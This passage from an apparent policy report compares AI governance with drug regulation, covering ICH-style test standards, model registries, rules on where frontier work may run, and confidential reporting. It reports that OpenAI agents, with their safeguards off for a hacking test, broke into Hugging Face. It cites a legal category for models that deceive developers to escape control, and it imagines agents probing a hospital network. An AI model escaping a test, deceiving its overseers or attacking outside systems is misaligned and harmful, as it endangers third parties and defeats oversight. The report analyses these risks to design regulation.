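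Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

An exemption is risky because companies that meet to discuss safety tests could easily go on to discuss launch dates or prices. Companies can learn from guidance when the government would sue them, but guidance does not stop private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued in September.

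The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to. Suppose four developers adopt the same 200 tasks for measuring hacking ability. Each can still release whatever it likes, and customers lose nothing. Now suppose they also agree not to release any model that completes more than 100 of the tasks. That may be wise, but it restricts what customers can buy, and a court would examine it much more closely. Under ICH's procedure, the companies would help design the tasks and a government would set the limit. Each developer would then be obeying a government rule instead of an agreement with its rivals, and American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask their government for a rule. This works only if a government is willing to set the limit, and so far the United States is not.

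### Adoption before membership

To join ICH, a regulator must first implement three of its guidelines. The AI network's founders could not have faced such a test, because they joined 20 months before the network finished its first guidance. That guidance is also addressed to outside evaluators and does not bind members.

The network could set entry conditions for newcomers, such as a law that lets a public body test models before release, use of the network's test methods, and a duty on developers to report serious incidents. Several current members, including the United States, would not meet these conditions, but ICH's founders did not have to pass an entry test either. ICH set conditions only for later applicants, which was unfair but raised standards in countries such as Nigeria.

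The certifying organization that Trager and colleagues propose would take the same idea much further. To be certified, a country would have to license the development of models above a computing threshold, the companies that train them, and large data centers. Their illustrative threshold is 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. A data center would count as large if it had more than 1,000 specialized chips. Operators of large data centers would have to account for every chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

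The organization would examine whether a country had passed these laws and could enforce them. It would normally leave the inspection of companies to a national regulator, which would keep their secrets. Trager and colleagues chose this design largely because international inspectors inside a laboratory could learn its methods and pass them to a rival state. A small country without such a regulator could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf.

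As a penalty, an uncertified country would lose trade in AI products and chips. Aviation already has a similar rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar the airlines of those that do not from operating in the United States.

A country that blocks imports must be able to defend the ban under World Trade Organization rules. Those rules permit restrictions that are necessary to protect life or health, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, with separate exceptions for national security. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also encourages countries to base their regulations on international standards, so a ban that enforced an agreed international standard would be easier to defend than one that enforced a single country's preferences. But Trager and colleagues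 acknowledge that lawyers still debate whether trade law covers AI.

The evidence offered for the proposal includes the record of similar regimes. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the international recommendations on money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. These figures have the same weakness as the claims for ICH. Aircraft became safer for many reasons, and a country can comply with the recommendations without reducing money laundering.

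The greater difficulty is that powerful states may not want to join. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, or starting with a small group and expanding. They also warn that if a country with a large market left, others might follow. A group without the United States would have little control over the chip supply and have to rely mostly on the import ban, which is harder to enforce.

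Nobody has created the organization. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the process and governments to agree on the organization's structure within six months. The summits held since then, in Britain, South Korea and France, produced voluntary statements instead, as the World Internet Conference records. China has proposed a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The United States does restrict chip exports, but it does so to hold back a rival, and a country cannot escape those controls just by regulating AI well.

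### Revision on a schedule

Medicine is a poor model for timely revision. ICH did not revise its Good Clinical Practice guideline for 20 years, and there is no public sign that WHO carried out the review its genome editing committee scheduled. An AI regime could take proposals once a year, as ICH does, but it would have to revise its standards much faster.

The AI institutes have no published timetable either. NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026) covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. The guidance appeared in July 2026, a year after the network's own test of agents and in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The members plan to work on agents next. The AI Act likewise directs the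 EU's AI Office to encourage revision of the code of practice but sets no date.

Frequent revision of a standard creates problems for laws that cite it. Such a law either stays tied to an old version or lets an outside body change what the law requires. This dilemma led the FDA to drop the Declaration of Helsinki. Companies also need to know some months ahead what their regulator will ask for.

The EU's code suggests a way to reduce both problems. According to NAAIMES, it requires a developer's tests to have internal validity (the test supports the conclusion), external validity (the result holds outside the laboratory) and reproducibility (someone else can get the same result). These requirements will not be out of date next year, so a law could state them permanently and leave the choice of tests to a list that the regulator revises twice a year. Each test on the list could carry an expiry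 date and lapse unless somebody renewed it. ICH guidelines do not lapse, and a regulator can go on using an old version for years.

### One test taken through ICH's five steps

Suppose the network wants a common test of whether a model can break into a company's computers without human help. The table compares the time ICH needed for the 2025 version of Good Clinical Practice with a rough estimate of the time the hacking test would need.

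| Step | What would happen | Good Clinical Practice | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Members define the question in a concept paper | About 2 months is normal | 2 months |
| 1 | Experts from governments and developers build simulated networks and agree on scoring | 42 months, together with Step 2 | 10 months |
| 2 | All sides seek consensus, and governments publish a draft | Included in Step 1 | 2 months |
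| 3 | Outsiders comment, and the experts revise the test and run it again | 20 months, including Step 4 | 5 months |
| 4 | Governments alone adopt the final version | Included in Step 3 | 1 month |
| 5 | Each government brings the test into its own rules | 6 months in the EU, 8 in the United States | 6 months, where a regulator already has the power |

The total is 26 months, compared with almost six years for Good Clinical Practice. The estimate for Step 1 is probably optimistic. The network took about seven months to go from its San Diego discussions to its first guidance, which was on an easier subject. In early 2026 AISI still listed how to test whole AI systems, rather than models alone, among the questions on which evaluators had no settled practice.

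Much of Step 1 would go into deciding how much effort evaluators should make to draw out a model's abilities. Suppose Britain's institute gives a model good hacking tools and several attempts, and it breaks into 12 of 20 simulated networks. Japan's institute gives the same model a plain instruction and one attempt, and it breaks into three. Both results are valid, but they measure different things. Under the network's guidance, evaluators should always score results in the same way, but may need to adapt the prompts to each model to find out what it can do. For a dangerous capability, the standard should require evaluators to seek the model's best performance, because an attacker will try more than once. It should also set a minimum number of attempts and a minimum set of tools.

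Step 3 would have to differ from ICH's practice of publishing the whole draft, because a developer could train a model on published test networks and spoil the result. The experts would have to publish the method and show the networks only to reviewers they trust. According to AISI, Canada's institute has argued for this kind of "selective disclosure". Withholding the networks would make public comment less useful, since most readers could not check whether the simulated networks resemble real ones.

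Step 5 would vary widely by country. The European Commission could use the test when it evaluates a model under the AI Act. The United States could add it to its voluntary program, which developers could decline to join. Members without a relevant law would have to pass one first, which could take years.

By the end of those 26 months, every leading model might break into all 20 simulated networks, and their scores would no longer distinguish them. The network could avoid this by putting only the test procedure through the five steps and letting a standing group of experts replace the simulated networks every three months. Regulators similarly let flu vaccine manufacturers change the strains regularly without repeating the whole approval process. If the experts kept a few old networks in each new set, they could still compare new models with earlier ones.

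Each government would still decide what score on the finished test is too high. The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and ICH similarly leaves each regulator to decide whether a drug's benefits justify its risks. The Commission might restrict a model that breaks into 12 of 20 computer networks while another government lets the developer release it. The developer could still prefer the second country, but it would have to present the same test result there.

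## What an AI regime could take from trial registries, location rules and confidential reporting

A shared hacking test is of little use to a regulator that doesn't know a model exists. Trial registries partly solve this problem in medicine, and several governments now require AI developers to file something similar. WHO's genome editing committee proposed a rule on where research may take place and a confidential way to report concerns. Both may suit AI better than genome editing, because a few companies own the chips that frontier work depends on, and outsiders can see very little of that work.

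### What developers already have to file

| Scheme | Who files | What they file | Who sees it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations | A notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it | The Commission; the public gets a list of models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
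| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | A risk framework, a report at each release, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and incidents within 15 days | The state; the public sees the framework and release reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same group | Much the same, plus a company registration; incidents within 72 hours | The state; the public also gets a list of companies | Registration open; in force January 1, 2027 |
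| China, generative AI measures | Public services that could influence opinion | A security assessment and details of the algorithm | The internet regulator; the public gets a list of services | In force since August 2023 |
| OECD, Hiroshima process | Any developer that volunteers | Answers to a questionnaire on managing risk | Everyone | Running since 2025 |

The EU comes closest to a registry of models. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may designate an unreported model as posing such a risk. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission considers a model's life to start with the large pre-training run. A developer planning a run far above the threshold should therefore notify the Commission early, perhaps before training starts, much as a trial sponsor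 registers before the first participant joins. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a company outside Europe must also appoint a representative in Europe before it puts a model on the market, which gives the Commission a contact.

New York registers companies instead of models. The final version of its law dates from March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The State Assembly's bill for the final amendments, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires large developers to file their names, addresses, main owners and contact people. They don't have to list models, training runs or experiments, although the state's new AI office may ask for more. The filing is closer to a business license than to a trial registration. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day on top of its fees, or $365,000 over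 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company required to file.

All these schemes are weak on models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how European and American rules treat such models. California and New York require summaries of the risks but not the test results behind them, and neither law gives officials an independent way to check. Both laws require developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. In the EU, developers owe the detailed report on a model only when they put the model on the market. A US federal bill from September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask.

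The World Internet Conference cites China's measures as part of the country's effort to reduce AI risks, but they exempt a company that doesn't offer its model to the Chinese public. The OECD's questionnaire covers a company's general practices, so an outsider can't use the answers to find a particular model.

### What a useful entry would contain

A registry for frontier AI would need entries for training runs and for dangerous experiments. One possible design is below.

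| Item | When the developer files it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, country, overseeing authority and rough size of the run | Before training | Everyone |
| Planned operations, chips and dates | Before training | The regulator |
| Data center and security arrangements | Before training | A few cleared officials |
| Planned tests, and who can stop the run | Before training, with an update before internal use | The regulator; the public gets a summary |
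| For an experiment: which safeguards are off, what the model can reach and how to shut it down | Before the experiment | The regulator |
| Results and incidents | Within days | The regulator; the public after a delay |

A regulator could check the size of a training run quite easily. An H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million. A cloud company would notice an order that large, and the regulator could compare its invoices with the developer's registry entry. Officials could also use the invoices to identify which companies to ask about their training runs. A developer with its own data center would be harder to check, though the regulator could make a rough estimate from its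 chip purchases and electricity use.

Computing power could also help define "extensive" internal use. Kwon and Casper mention a limit on the total computing a model uses after training. If the limit were 1% of the computing used in training, a model trained with 10^26 operations would reach it in about a month on 1,000 chips. Such a limit is easy to verify but a poor measure of danger, because a model that summarizes email for a month may use more computing than one that hacks into a bank's systems.

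Experiments are harder for a registry to cover because even small ones can be dangerous. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July after the company had turned off their usual safeguards to test their hacking skills. A registry would have to cover such tests based on their conditions, such as missing safeguards or a possible route to the internet, regardless of their size.

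Incident reports would not fill this gap. Under New York's definitions, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, which counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute at length whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified. Good Clinical Practice has a much lower threshold, requiring an investigator to report a serious adverse event in a single patient.

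### Trade secrets and security

A rival could learn from a detailed public registry entry how much a company was spending and when to expect its next model, and a spy could learn where to find the weights. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model may be more valuable than anything the company has released, and so a better target for theft. A regulator's files on every large training run would also attract thieves. Officials should therefore keep as few records as possible and read the detailed test results at the company's offices.

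New York favors secrecy for incident reports. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state has exempted them from its public records law. From 2028, the AI office will publish a yearly summary without names, but there are so few large developers that readers may guess which one had the accident. The rule for documents that companies publish themselves is better, because a developer that blacks out trade secrets must describe the kind of information it removed, give its reason, and keep the full text for five years.

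Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. Reporters could find He Jiankui's embryo experiment because anyone could read the Chinese registry. A short public entry naming the developer, the country and the overseeing authority would let outsiders ask awkward questions without helping a thief very much.

Companies might welcome some standardization of incident reporting, since one incident may now require a report within 72 hours in New York and another within 15 days in California. New York's AI office may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if it is at least as strict, but the office has no such arrangement for foreign rules. Regulators could start with a common form, as ICH did with license applications. The form need not reveal more than companies already report.

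### Where frontier work may take place

Under a location rule for AI, nobody could train, test or internally use a frontier model in a country without law and oversight for such work. The engineers, chips and weights may be in different countries, so the rule would have to define where the work happens. The location of the chips that run the model is the most practical choice, because an inspector can visit them and a government can cut off their power.

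Existing laws use broader definitions. New York's covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so an office of researchers there might be enough to bring a model under the law. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that the EU's Act applies once somebody in the EU uses the output of a company's internal AI system, even if the company never releases the system. These definitions are harder to escape but harder to enforce, because the regulator may have no access to the machines.

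A literal location rule would cause trouble first in the United States, which has no general federal law on frontier models. California and New York have passed laws, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) adds that one in Illinois starts in 2027. But two of the largest AI data centers are in Tennessee and Indiana. The rule's drafters would have to decide whether a California law that covers a California company's operations in Tennessee counts as oversight there.

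The rule would have stronger enforcers in AI than in genome editing, where it depended mostly on funders, journals and universities. A government that licenses chip exports could forbid the buyer to use the chips for frontier work in a country without oversight. Cloud companies could put the same condition in their contracts. Neither measure would affect a developer that already owned enough chips in a lenient country.

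WHO's committee never defined adequate oversight, and an AI rule would need a definition because passing a law is much quicker than building an agency. Spangler (2026) reported in September, about three months before New York's law takes effect, that the state's new AI oversight office had its first full-time hire (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and it sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A reasonable minimum for adequate oversight would be an agency that can enter a data center, order a test to stop, and employ or borrow people who understand what they find there.

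Many countries could not meet that standard soon. The World Internet Conference, in a report with Chinese and British co-leads, says that uneven capacity to govern AI already hinders cooperation. It also criticizes export controls as zero-sum. Many governments would see a location rule that rich countries enforced through chips as another such control.

Letting countries borrow oversight would soften the rule. If Kenya wanted to host a large data center before it had its own inspectors, it could invite Britain's AI Security Institute to inspect the site for three years and train Kenyan staff, while keeping the power to refuse any project. The rule should also exempt ordinary uses of AI. A Kenyan company that adapts a small model for local languages poses little of the risk the rule is meant to address.

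### The objection that the rule protects incumbents

The countries that already have AI laws, or could write them quickly, are mostly the ones where the leading developers work. A location rule would let those companies continue while a new competitor elsewhere waited for its government to hire inspectors. The incumbents also have more lawyers, and might lobby for expensive requirements because smaller rivals could not afford them.

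The burden of oversight on newcomers depends largely on the compute threshold above which it applies. Scholefield and colleagues collected proposals for international agreements with thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^21 operations costs about $1,400, so the lowest threshold would cover student projects and could shut down university research in dozens of countries. A run of 10^25 costs about $14 million. If oversight added $2 million, the cost would rise by 14%, which a new company would notice. At 10^26, the same $2 million would add only 1.4%. A high threshold would therefore address most of the concern about new companies, but not the concern about countries that want to host large projects and have no regulator.

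Exempting companies with low revenue is a worse answer. In California and New York, the duty to report on internal use applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A startup with several billion dollars from investors but no revenue could train a model as powerful as its rivals' without sending the state any quarterly summaries. It would still have to report critical incidents, but by then the harm may have happened. The size of the training run is a better guide to risk than revenue, at least for companies that can raise that much money.

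### Reporting concerns across borders

An employee may know about a dangerous test long before a regulator does. California's law requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and to update them monthly on any investigation. But the law's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A contractor, or an engineer who discovers a problem by chance, may not qualify. New York's law has no comparable protection, according to Kwon and Casper, though members of the public can report incidents to the state's AI office.

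Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes three channels at the European Commission: a complaint form for anyone, another for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential tool for people who work with AI developers. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably use the confidential tool, but European law would not stop an American employer from firing her.

There is little public evidence of how often people use these channels, or of what regulators do with the reports. The Hugging Face break-in is a discouraging example. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Commission could not yet enforce its rules on general-purpose models at the time. Some people close to the companies are clearly willing to talk, since they told a reporter in November about the fears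 inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They may have used official channels as well.

No international body is responsible for receiving such reports. The network of government AI institutes writes test methods and does not investigate complaints. National regulators can share reports within limits. California's law allows officials to send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but foreign regulators are not on the list. New York's office may share with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. But New York's promise of confidentiality would not bind a foreign government, so the two would need an agreement first.

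Narayan proposes that American states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. An international version could be a small office, perhaps attached to the AI institutes' network, that receives reports, removes details that identify the sender, and forwards each report to whichever government could act. This would be cheaper than an international inspectorate, and no state would have to give up its powers. China's absence from the network would be a problem, because Chinese employees would take a great risk by reporting to a body of mostly Western governments.

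The office would also have to guard against misuse. An informant might attach stolen code or instructions for an attack, and a state could send false complaints to provoke an inspection of a foreign rival. The office could refuse weights, code and technical instructions, and ask only what happened, where, and who knew. It should seek some confirmation before it involves a government that competes with the accused company's home country.

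### A developer that moves its tests abroad

Suppose an American developer with $10 billion in revenue has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The developer wants to test how well 500 copies of the model can work together to hack with their safeguards off. Preparing a secure site at home would take a month, but a data center in a country with no AI law has 2,000 chips available now. The developer, which sells nothing in that country, copies the weights there, and its engineers run the test from San Francisco for a month.

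Under the laws of late 2026, regulators might never notice. California would get a quarterly summary of internal risks, which might not mention where the test ran. New York's law would apply only if some of the work on the model took place there. The European Commission might know about the model if the company planned to sell it in Europe, but it probably wouldn't have a detailed report yet. The host government would have no rule to enforce.

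| Feature | What it would reveal | What it would delay | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry for the training run | That the model exists, and who oversees it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Registry entry for the experiment | The host country and the missing safeguards | The test, if the law sets a notice period | The test, if the home regulator can refuse it |
| Location rule | That the host has no oversight | The test, until the host builds an agency or the company finds another site | The test at that site, if the data center's owner complies |
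| Confidential report | What happened during the test | Nothing | Possibly a second test |

The company might not file an entry for the experiment. Checking invoices would probably not expose the omission, because a month on 2,000 chips would cost under $3 million and amount to about 2 × 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the training run and below the thresholds in American and European law. If the registry already listed the model, a better rule would require the developer to update the entry before copying the weights to another country. That would also address a security risk, since the weights may be easier to steal from the foreign site than from the company's own.

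The penalty would have to be large to deter a company from moving. Suppose moving saves a month, and a month's lead over its rivals is worth $100 million to the company. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which would not change the decision even if detection were certain. If the company's turnover is $10 billion, a home regulator that could impose the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover could fine it $300 million. The company would then do better to stay if it thought the chance of being caught was more than one in three.

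The location rule does not depend on the company's honesty, provided the data center's owner wants to keep buying American chips. The owner would ask the company for proof of oversight and turn it away if it had none. The host country might then pass a short law within weeks, which would satisfy a rule that required only a law. If the rule also required a working agency, the company would probably find it faster to prepare the site at home.

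Suppose the test goes ahead and a technician at the data center sees the agents probing a hospital's network. She works for a contractor in a country without AI whistleblower protection and has no obvious person to tell. An international office could alert the hospital and pass the report to California, which could question the company. Police in the host country might also act under an ordinary law against hacking. The agents might already be inside the hospital's network by then, but a quick warning could limit the damage.

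All of this depends on the company having a home government that cares. If the developer were based in the host country, owned its chips and sold nothing abroad, no foreign regulator could make it register, and a location rule would affect only its future chip purchases. The technician's report might still get out, but the office that received it could do little more than warn the likely targets.
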